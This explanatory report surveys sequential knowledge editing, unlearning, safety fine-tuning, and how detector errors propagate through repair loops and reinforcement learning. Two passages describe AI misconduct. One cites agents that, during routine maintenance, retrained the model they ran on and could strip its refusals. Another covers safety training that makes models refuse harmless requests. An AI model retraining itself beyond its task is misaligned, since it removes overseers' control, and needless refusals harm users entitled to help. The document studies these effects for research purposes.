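This reproduces the batch answer because MEMIT's batch formula depends on the edits only through these two sums. Each new edit adds one term to *A* and one to *B*, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. Both matrices stay the same size however many edits they cover.

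The drug example shows how this differs from ordinary sequential editing. Suppose *λ*₁ is 100, *λ*₂ is 1 and *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ is the identity matrix. After the paracetamol edit, the model gives 4.02 grams for paracetamol and 0.01 grams for ibuprofen. The developer then adds the correct ibuprofen dose as a second edit. The original model already had this dose right, so *r* for this edit is zero and *B* doesn't change. *A* gains the ibuprofen key, and recalculating from the original weights gives 4.03 grams for paracetamol and 1.18 grams for ibuprofen. In the earlier example, a second ROME edit corrected the ibuprofen dose but raised the paracetamol dose to 4.72 grams.

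The equivalence is mathematically exact, but rounding can break it. Liu and colleagues implemented the same method in three ways and ran each version through 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B. The version that recalculated the weights from *W*₀ every time matched batch editing, with 91.3% success. The second version updated the previous weights instead and reached 88.2%. The third also updated the inverse of *A* from its previous value, so rounding errors accumulated in both places, and success fell to 81.2%.

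The team claims a speed of 9 hours for 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT, but that figure comes from its least accurate program. The accurate version has to invert a large matrix before each release. A developer who releases updates weekly could add to the sums as flags arrive and invert the matrix only once per release.

Editing several layers can also break the equivalence. The guarantee holds if each layer has its own independent targets, as in the team's main experiments. In MEMIT's usual procedure, however, changing an early layer alters the keys and corrections that reach later layers, so the sums for those layers become outdated. Success on CounterFact was 89.7% with targets taken from the original model and 93.8% with targets taken from the current edited model, compared with 92.1% for true batch editing. Losing the equivalence therefore doesn't necessarily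 make the edits worse, but the proof that the weights stay within a fixed limit no longer applies.

### How intact is the edited model?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3-8B, making one edit at a time, and the results show both its strength and its limits. All scores are percentages.

| Score | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
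|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Generality | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| SST (judging sentiment) | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

The model clearly hasn't collapsed. The two-point fall in MMLU may be chance. All the general scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so a two-point fall would be a difference of four questions.

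Generality is a bigger problem for a repair loop, because users rarely repeat a flagged prompt word for word, and about half of the CounterFact corrections failed on rephrased prompts. Most of that weakness was already present after the first 1,000 edits, so it isn't mainly due to the length of the series.

On Llama 3, GRACE and another method called SERAC left the original weights untouched and still scored only 21.6% on locality, so a score of 8.8% doesn't mean that the edits changed more than nine in ten unrelated answers. The test probably counts correct answers, many of which the original model never gave. The test is also demanding because CounterFact's questions are about other subjects that share the edited fact's original answer, such as other universities in the same city.

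It is fairer to compare an edited model's score with an unedited model's. On Llama 3, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, close to that 21.6%. For Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues give no unedited score, so the damage from the first 1,000 edits is unknown. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, locality fell by more than a fifth, while MMLU fell by less than 3% of its value. It is fair to say that Qwen3-8B kept its general abilities, but its knowledge of facts similar to the edited ones was damaged, which a developer who looked only at the MMLU score would miss.

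### What editing tests leave out

Scores with the same name can measure different things. Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice. The usual CounterFact score, which Zhang and colleagues report, requires only that the new answer be more likely than the old one, so a broken model can score around 50% by chance. In their tests, Llama 3 edited with plain MEMIT had lost nearly all its general ability by 3,000 edits, yet it scored 62.3% on CounterFact after 10,000.

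Measures of side effects can mislead in the other direction. Ma and colleagues use "specificity" to mean how well a model preserves unrelated knowledge. Llama 3's specificity on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check, rose from 0.26% before editing to 69.2% after 20,000 StableEdit edits. That increase can't reflect preserved knowledge, because the model showed almost none before editing. The edits probably taught the model what kind of answer the dataset expects, which could hide real losses.

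Wanli Yang and colleagues had earlier shown that a single ROME edit can destroy a model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), they criticised how the field tests edits. They mainly objected to "teacher forcing", in which the model predicts each word of an answer after being shown the correct words before it. Suppose the right answer is "4 grams a day" and the model would have begun with "6". The tester replaces the "6" with "4", and the model gets credit for "grams a day". The test also reveals how long the answer should be. When the models had to write answers unaided, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier papers. Editing methods also failed badly after only 1,000 edits in a row.

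That study predates batch-equivalent editing and StableEdit, so it doesn't refute their results, but it shows why a high success rate should be checked by having the model write freely. Liu and colleagues' four tests of general ability use only classification and multiple-choice questions, which could miss damage to longer answers.

Even after a few edits, the wording of a question affects whether the model gives the edited answer. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) edited several facts about the same subject, then asked about them in the form of an instruction, such as "answer the following question in a few words". On Qwen2.5-7B, an editing method called MEMIT-Merge succeeded 99.2% of the time with the original wording, but only 75.5% with instructions.

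Several facts about one subject share a single key, so the editor needs one value that produces all the right answers. Such a value leaves little room for error. On average, the model could tolerate a shift of about 93 units in the value for a single fact, but only 23 in the value for several facts. Rewording the question as an instruction moved the value by about 26. A repair loop could easily run into this problem if, for example, users flag a drug's dose, side effects and brand name in the same week.

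RoSE, the paper's own editing method, raised success with instructions to 86.7%, but its advantage didn't last on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, its combined score for success, rephrasing and locality fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. On Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE still led the other methods after 40 edits, with 64.9%. These scores measure whether the model recalls edited facts when given an instruction, so they don't show a general loss of the ability to follow instructions.

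RoSE also drops the covariance matrix, the summary of old keys that MEMIT uses to protect stored facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* argues that the matrix magnifies small differences in wording and is unnecessary because keys for different subjects are already nearly at right angles. That may hold for a handful of edits, but even small overlaps can add up over thousands. The paper also found overlaps of about 0.5 between similar subjects, such as the iPhone 11 and iPhone 16, and editing one changed the other with or without the matrix.

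### Storing corrections outside, or starting again

A developer can avoid accumulated damage by storing corrections outside the original weights. Liu and colleagues compared several such methods with their own after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. The last three columns are percentages.

| Method | Where it keeps corrections | Memory (GB) | Time per edit (s) | Success | Generality | Locality |
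|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | Examples in the prompt | 46 | 1.28 | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| GRACE | Lookup table | 36 | 0.55 | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| WISE | Added adapter | 37 | 0.38 | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | Added memory weights | 39 | 0.47 | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | The model's own weights | 36 | 0.32 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

GRACE reproduced every correction without changing any unrelated answers, but its corrections rarely carried over to rephrased questions. IKE did better on rephrasing by putting worked examples into the prompt, but it needed 10 GB more memory and four times the processing time of batch-equivalent editing. IKE also depends on the model's ability to learn from examples, and its success fell to 75% on the older GPT-J. External memory therefore suits corrections that must take effect immediately without changing other answers,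 while weight edits worked on more rephrased questions in this test.

The other way to avoid accumulated damage is to return periodically to the original model and train it on all the corrections so far. OpenAI and Meta describe such updates, which start from earlier base weights. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the developer has to keep all the corrections, mix them with ordinary training data so that the model doesn't lose other skills, and repeat the release tests. Users also have to wait for the next update, unless a filter or external memory handles the flagged outputs until then.

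Batch-equivalent editing offers a version of this fresh start that takes less computation, as long as the base model stays the same. A new base model has different keys and needs different corrections, so the developer would have to build both sums again. Extracting the keys and corrections for 10,000 facts took Liu and colleagues about 8 hours on one graphics processor, so rebuilding the sums is practical for an 8-billion-parameter model. The developer would still have to store the original requests.

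### From single facts to behaviour

Editing gets harder when edits go even slightly beyond single facts. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* also tested edits to the definitions of concepts. After 100 such edits to Llama 2 with ROME, only 28% still worked, or 46% with PRUNE, and general abilities declined faster than with factual edits. The model also often kept the old examples of a concept even though it could recite the new definition.

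Facts from real conversations are also hard to add through editing. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* tested whether edited models could answer questions about personal details taken from long dialogues. With RoSE, the best editing method, the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 22% to 25%, compared with 9% to 11% for the unedited models.

Behavioural repairs, such as reducing flattery, fit these methods even less well. MEMIT and AlphaEdit attach each correction to a subject, such as paracetamol, and need a definite answer to store there. Flattery has no single subject, and the right response differs from one conversation to the next. The arithmetic of batch-equivalent editing would work for any set of keys and corrections, but someone would first have to express "flatter less" in that form. Lifelong normalization is easier to adapt because it can use the gradient from any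 training objective, including one that rewards a refusal. But if every repair pushes the model towards refusing, subtracting the running mean could remove that shared push, which is part of what the developer wants.

The long series of edits in these studies, from 10,000 to 2 million, all used factual questions or claims. They show that a model can survive many weight changes, but not how many repairs to its behaviour it could take.

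## Do repeated safety repairs and removals wear a model down too?

Repeated removals can ruin a model much faster than repeated factual edits do. With the simplest method, an 8-billion-parameter model broke down within 60 removal requests. Newer methods slow the decline but don't prevent it over a long series. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose also tends to weaken a model's refusals, while training it to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests.

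### Training in reverse

Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove her home address from a model. The ideal result would be a model trained from scratch without the address, but retraining for every request would cost far too much. Many cheaper methods build on gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to make it worse at predicting the address.

Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log *p*, by raising the probability *p* of the correct next word. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be removed. The loss doubles as *p* falls from 1% to 0.01% and rises without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the algorithm can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped outputting the address.

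The strength of each step makes this worse. In both ordinary training and gradient ascent, the push on the model's score for a word is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's probability. Ordinary training raises *p*, so the push fades as the model learns, but gradient ascent lowers *p*, so the push grows from 0.1 when *p* is 90% to 0.99 when *p* is 1%. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the gradient never shrinks below a fixed size, so the process never settles (*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, 2025).

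The damage spreads because most words in any text are common. Making "she lives at 14 Elm Street" less likely can also make "lives at" and "Street" less likely elsewhere. One request may do little harm, but removal requests often resemble one another. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *FIT to Forget* that similar requests repeatedly lower the probabilities of the same common words. Once those probabilities approach zero, the model loses distinctions that depend on those words. Long series of factual edits have the same weakness.

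Developers can limit the damage by training on a "retain set" of ordinary examples at the same time. They can also use negative preference optimization (NPO), which weakens the push against a text as the text becomes less likely. In a simple setting, NPO multiplies the push by 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the text's current probability divided by its original one. The multiplier starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 once the text is 1% as likely as before. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports that NPO's inventors proved it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

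### How fast the damage adds up

Even a small loss per removal compounds. Ren and colleagues calculate that a model losing 3% of its usefulness with each removal would lose about 45% after 20 removals, and they note that the real loss per removal is often larger.

To measure the loss properly, researchers need to know how the model would behave if it had never seen the removed text. Xu and colleagues therefore used 600 invented samples of personal, copyrighted and harmful text. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on all the samples and a reference copy on only the samples to be kept. A perfect removal would make the first copy behave exactly like the reference copy.

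Removing all the targeted samples from Llama 3 8B in a single step had minimal side effects. Using gradient ascent on one removal request after another lowered accuracy on both the removed and the retained samples, and it had dropped steeply after only 25 requests. Removal is meant to lower accuracy only on the removed samples, so the drop on the retained ones means that the method is breaking the model.

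The table shows how closely each model matched its reference copy on the retained samples (1 is a perfect match) and its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 60 requests | Llama 3 8B, 300 requests | GSM8K after 300 (%) | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests | GSM8K after 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 1 | 1 | 58.8 | 1 | 1 | 84.8 |
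| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 50.8 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 57.9 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.68 | 0.60 | 53.0 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 73.1 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 57.0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 74.3 |

Gradient ascent also scored zero for forgetting on Llama because it erased too aggressively. The forgetting score is based on how closely a model matches the reference copy, and a model that never saw a sentence still gives it some probability. The damaged model gave the erased sentences almost no probability. It also scored 24.4% on MMLU, about what guessing would get.

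Qwen3-14B lasted longer under gradient ascent but had reached zero by 180 requests. It differs from Llama in more than size, so this comparison can't show that larger models last longer.

FIT, a method from Xu's team, skips text that duplicates earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher removal method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. Choosing the removal method had the largest effect. Without that step, Llama's GSM8K score fell to 14.1% after 300 requests. Even with all three steps, Qwen, the larger model, lost more than 10 points on GSM8K, so FIT did not fully preserve its general abilities.

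These tests may also overstate or otherwise misrepresent how well the methods work, because the models had learned the invented samples only shortly before removal. Ren and colleagues point out that such knowledge is more separate and easier to control than what a model learns in its original training.

### Why the fifth removal costs more than the first

Losses can also accelerate. Wuerkaixi's team removed facts about 20 invented authors, taken from the TOFU benchmark, from a small open model called Phi-1.5, four authors at a time. With NPO and a retain set, the model's utility score fell from 0.524 to 0.482 after the first removal, then to 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and 0.184. The last removal lowered the score about three times as much as the first.

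To check whether the later groups were simply harder to remove, the team also removed each group separately from the original model, matching the amount of forgetting in the two conditions. Utility fell further in the sequential series, and the gap widened with each group. Removing the groups in sequence therefore added to the loss, beyond the effect of each group's difficulty.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this "cascading degradation". Removing the first authors had already lowered the probability of correct answers about the later ones, because their texts had much in common. The developer then applied a full-strength removal to the later authors, which was stronger than needed for facts that were already partly removed. A service that deletes one user's blog posts after another's would face the same problem, since many of the posts share a structure and subject.

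Their own method, ALKN, sets a weaker target for text the model has partly forgotten and steers each removal towards different weights. After all five groups were removed, the model's utility was 0.453. Removing three Harry Potter books in turn from Llama 2 7B was harder, and ALKN's score on a broad test of what the model knew before fell from 0.764 to 0.562. That was still better than NPO with a retain set, which fell to zero.

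Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to stop removals from interfering with each other. AlphaEdit projects factual edits away from stored facts, and this method, COP, projects each removal away from text that the developer has already removed. It changes the gradient *G* of each layer to:

*G*′ = *G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

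*I* is the identity matrix, and the columns of *V* are the main input directions that previously removed texts produced in that layer. Changing the weights further along those directions could bring the old text back, or erase it more thoroughly than requested and damage the model. After each removal, COP adds new directions to *V*, so the developer doesn't have to keep the deleted text.

The team tested COP on Llama 3.2 1B with five requests, each covering two invented authors. The original utility was 0.599.

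| Removal method | Final utility alone | Final utility with COP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| Training the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 |

COP helped the cruder methods a great deal and the better ones modestly, but the projection can also weaken forgetting. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the model's outputs and the removed answers was 0.21 with NPO alone and 0.33 with NPO and COP together. The "I don't know" result also matters for safety repairs, because training a model to decline a few questions evidently damaged its answers to many others.

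In these tests, ALKN's utility fell to 0.004 after five requests, even though Belieni and colleagues tuned every method for its best trade-off. The two teams used different models, and because their results conflict, a developer can't pick a removal method from one paper's ranking.

COP also has a limited capacity. Each request may reserve up to 256 input directions in every layer. Many layers in the 1-billion-parameter model have 2,048 inputs, so eight requests that used the full allowance would leave no directions in those layers free to edit. A lower limit would make room for more requests but protect each one less. Belieni's team tested only five requests, on models of at most 3 billion parameters, and did not try to recover the deleted text.

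A developer could avoid repeated edits by returning to the original model and removing everything at once, as Ren and colleagues suggest. That fits the finding that a single large removal did little harm to Llama 3 8B. But the developer would have to keep a copy of the text that people asked it to delete, or at least a sample. Ren's team cites research in which a random 5% of the text worked about as well as all of it. *ICCU* (2026) describes collecting removal requests and processing them in periodic rounds, because updating the model for each one is impractical. In 2025 Ren and colleagues found no commercial product that offered unlearning, so there is no public record of how any of these methods perform on real requests, including those made in good faith.

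### Updates that weaken refusals

A model's refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to change them. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although harmful training data did more damage. Filtering the training data does little to prevent this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can catch explicitly harmful examples but usually miss harmless ones that weaken safety.

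In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) ran the experiment closest to a series of product updates. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. After each task they merged the changes into the weights and tested the model on 240 harmful requests. Both models ended up more likely to comply than at the start. Much of the variation was associated with the last task in the sequence, so a safety test after one update may not predict the result of the next.

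Small factual edits may have a similar effect. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that a few dozen edits compromised safety, even in safety-trained models. General benchmarks can miss such changes. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered answer to one in a passage it had just read. With the most cautious editing method, that preference varied 36% less between unedited facts, while the MMLU score stayed the same. Anand didn't test refusals, so this is only indirect evidence about safety.

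User feedback could have the same effect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a model that learns from user satisfaction. Because most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, the model learns over thousands of conversations to give way more often, and its original safety test results no longer describe its behavior. This is an argument without measured rates to support it, though OpenAI's GPT‑4o update, which made the model flatter users, may be a precedent.

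An update that weakens refusals may not be the developer's decision. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, AI agents doing routine software maintenance retrained the model they ran on, and such retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned.

### When refusal training goes too far

The obvious remedy is to include refusals in every update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by mixing 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and the other 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer.

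On Mistral, harmful compliance ended an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's rate. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 53.4 points, even though three in ten of the safety examples trained the model to answer. The harmless requests in the test resembled harmful ones, so an ordinary user would get fewer refusals than the test produced. A developer could easily overlook the increase because scores on the three tasks stayed about the same.

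The same safety examples did much less harm when the team used distillation, training the model to match the original model's word probabilities on them instead of training it directly on the supplied answers. Harmful compliance fell by 5.4 points and refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.1. Distillation suits a developer who wants to keep existing behaviour through an unrelated update. It is a poor way to repair a flagged fault that the original model already had, because it trains the new model to copy the old one.

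Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured refusals of harmless requests only before the first update and after the third, so their results show that repeated refusal training can leave a model far too cautious, but not whether the problem grew with each update.

Refusals spread to similar prompts for much the same reason that correcting a model's answer about paracetamol changed its answer about ibuprofen. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B through safety training and found that toxic prompts and harmless prompts that only sound toxic had closely linked effects on its learning. Teaching the model to refuse a question about killing a person can therefore make it more likely to refuse one about killing a frozen computer program. These unnecessary refusals appeared early in training.

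*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may reject harmless questions even when every safety label in their training data is correct. Repeated repairs could therefore make a model overcautious even if the detector that flags outputs were perfect, and false alarms from an imperfect detector would add to the problem.

Safety repairs can still work. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an automated agent that fine-tunes models to fix reported safety failures. It reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). But a developer who judges repairs only by counting unsafe answers will tend to accept every repair that adds refusals.

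*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a repair loop whose release gate counts both unsafe behaviour and refusals of harmless requests. The loop changes Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions rather than its weights, so it avoids the accumulated damage described above. Over seven rounds, the gate accepted two of eight candidate versions. The first cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% without increasing unsafe behaviour, and the second reduced unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to zero without adding refusals. The counts were small (1.1% was one answer in 90), and the gate initially rejected the first of these two versions because a technical error had left one answer out of the count.

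## What do a detector's mistakes do to the model it corrects?

When a model is already good, most of the outputs its detector flags are fine, so editing the model after every flag can make it worse. The same detector's mistakes do much less harm in reinforcement learning, which also learns from the outputs that pass. But this depends on the mistakes being random. If the model can produce a kind of bad output that reliably passes, training will make that kind of output more common.

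### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 0.1% are bad. Its detector catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 900 |
| Good | 999,000 | 9,990 |

The developer receives 10,890 flags, and about 92% of them are false alarms. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the good outputs produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the bad ones.

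Security teams have long had to deal with alerts that are mostly false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Text filters can have the same problem. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for harm. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct for social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of money mules. The service flagged no harmless English messages in three other categories, but each of those tests had fewer than 120 harmless messages, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate at which only one flag in five would be correct.

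### Where the failure rate settles

A simple model shows what happens if the developer edits after every flag. It is an illustration, not a measured result. In each round, the detector checks the model's answer to every prompt in a fixed set. Let *x* be the share of answers that are bad, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. An edit after a true flag repairs the answer with probability *s*, and an edit after a false alarm breaks a good answer with probability *h*. After one round, the failure rate is:

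*x*′ = *x* − *Csx* + *Fh*(1 − *x*)

It stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, which happens at:

*x* = *Fh* / (*Cs* + *Fh*)

If every edit changes the answer (*s* = *h* = 1), the example detector gives a failure rate of 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the starting rate. Most of the increase happens in the first round, which repairs 900 answers and breaks 9,990.

The formula doesn't include the starting rate, so a model that began with 20% bad answers would also end up at 1.1%, which would be a large improvement. A model that began below 1.1% would get worse.

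*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses this as a break-even condition. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, a revision step helps only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the share of right answers it spoils. That multiplier is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 999 at 99.9%, the accuracy in this example. A loop that spoils 1% of good answers would therefore have to correct more than 999% of the bad ones to help, which is impossible. Catching every bad output would lower the settling point only from 1.10% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower it to 0.11%.

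Experiments in which models revise their answers, with no change to their weights, support this way of counting. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems, its score fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that it had only nine wrong answers to correct and must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same kind of round-by-round formula and found that the two rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

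The illustration makes several assumptions that a real loop may not meet:

- **Every false alarm breaks an answer.** This is pessimistic, since an editor who works out the right answer may simply confirm the original. The example loop does no net harm if *h* is below about 9% of *s*.
- **An edit affects only the answer that triggered it.** Real edits also change other answers, for better or worse.
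- **The detector's mistakes are fresh in every round.** A real detector may miss the same bad answer every time, so the loop would never repair it.
- **The rates stay constant.** In practice, they can change as the model changes.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) offers some evidence on how often a false alarm does harm. It inserted a low-confidence tag after reasoning that was sound so far and prompted models to rethink. Afterwards, a Qwen model still reached the right answer 84.0% of the time, a Mistral model 58.3% and a Llama model 53.4%. Some of the wrong answers would have occurred without the tag, and the experiment didn't change any weights. But the error rates are high enough that a developer shouldn't assume a false alarm is harmless.

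### What human review changes

A human reviewer can check each flag before the developer edits the model. The table shows the first round in the same example, assuming each reviewer is as accurate on true flags as on false alarms. The last column shows where the failure rate settles over many rounds.

| Reviewer's accuracy | True flags approved | False alarms approved | Edits that hit good outputs | Failure rate settles at |
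|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 9,990 | 92% | 1.10% |
| 90% | 810 | 999 | 55% | 0.12% |
| 95% | 855 | 500 | 37% | 0.058% |
| 99% | 891 | 100 | 10% | 0.011% |

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time removes most of the damage but still leaves the model slightly worse than its starting rate of 0.1%. At 95% accuracy, the loop improves the model, even though more than a third of the edits target good outputs.

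*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* gives a break-even rule for acting on flags. Acting is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are correct, times the gain from acting on a correct flag, exceeds the share that are wrong, times the loss from acting on a wrong one. If fixing a bad output matters as much as breaking a good one, more than half of the approved edits must target bad outputs. The required share is higher if breaking a good output matters more, for example because the edited model gives a dangerous dose.

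Review is also slow. At one minute per flag, the first round would take about 180 hours. The reviewer would see eleven false alarms for every true flag. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that security analysts can't sustain attention on a rule that produces mostly noise. A tired reviewer may start rejecting flags out of habit or approving them without reading closely.

### When every output gets a score

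In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the detector gives each answer a 0 if it flags it and a 1 otherwise. Training then makes answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how detector mistakes affect this process. A good answer passes with probability 1 − *F*, and a bad one passes with probability 1 − *C*. If a share *x* of the answers are bad, the average score is:

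(1 − *x*)(1 − *F*) + *x*(1 − *C*) = 1 − *F* − (*C* − *F*)*x*

Subtracting this average from each kind of answer's own expected score gives the direction in which training pushes it:

- **Good answers:** (*C* − *F*)*x*
- **Bad answers:** −(*C* − *F*)(1 − *x*)

If the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, training favours good answers. If the two are equal, the detector gives no useful direction. If the false-alarm rate is higher, training favours bad answers. Rad and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, the failure rate changes at the speed:

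d*x*/d*t* = −*η*(*C* − *F*)*x*²(1 − *x*)² / *σ*

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything except *C* − *F* is positive as long as the model gives some good answers and some bad ones, so the sign of *C* − *F* determines whether the model improves. For the example detector, *C* − *F* is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, so the same detector that made a repair loop eleven times worse would work well for training here.

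To test the prediction, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Their detector was a set of unit tests, which run a program and check its results, and they randomly reversed some of the verdicts. They repeated each setting five times and tested the trained models on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems on the first attempt.

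| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Problems solved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved even when the detector rejected 70% of its correct programs, but collapsed when the false-alarm rate was only 10 points above the catch rate. This strongly supports the threshold, at least for random errors on one small model.

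The experiment provides less support for another prediction, that random errors slow learning without lowering the model's final accuracy. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when models trained with worse detectors were still behind. Rad and colleagues also left out the KL penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its original version. With that penalty, their theory predicts that a worse detector leaves the model with a higher failure rate however long it trains.

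The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that misses do more harm than false alarms, and the team warns developers about this. But this result may depend on how often the model fails. For a model that starts with 87% bad answers, the team's formula predicts faster initial learning with many false alarms than with many misses, which matches the experiment. It predicts the reverse for a model that fails only 0.1% of the time, because false alarms then add most of the random variation in the scores.

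### Why the two calculations disagree

The repair loop responds only to flagged outputs, not to the 989,010 good outputs that pass, so its result depends on how many good and bad outputs the detector flags. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, compares the average score of good answers with the average score of bad ones. A good answer passes 99 times for every time the detector flags it, so the passes outweigh the false alarms. The number of good outputs therefore doesn't affect the direction of reinforcement learning's training.

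In this example, reinforcement learning is safer than the repair loop but could be slow to remove a rare fault. If only 0.1% of answers are bad, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no bad answer, and the model learns little about its failures from those groups.

Weight editing and reinforcement learning also differ in the size of each change. An editor usually keeps changing the weights until the flagged answer changes, so one false alarm can be enough to make a correct answer wrong. In reinforcement learning, one wrong score makes a small adjustment that other scores can cancel.

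A developer can get some of the same protection by running several checks before each edit. Suppose the developer edits only if at least two of three independent checks flag an output. The example detector's false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.03%, and its catch rate would rise from 90% to 97.2%. The failure rate would then settle at about 0.03% without human review.

Independent checks are hard to get. If a detector flags a correct warning about liver damage because it mentions overdose, it will probably flag the warning again on a second and third check. Different detectors can also share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one that found the votes of nine leading AI judges together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

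### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the pattern of random mistakes affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed the verdict on every program in a group.

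With correct verdicts, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the average score by less than 1 percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it much more. Given the margins of error, the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points, so these results don't establish a safe error rate.

The model can still learn when some groups are reversed. Each reversed group pushes training in exactly the opposite direction, so if a share *p* of the groups are reversed, the average push is 1 − 2*p* times its normal strength. With 30% reversed, the average push is still in the right direction, at 40% of its normal strength.

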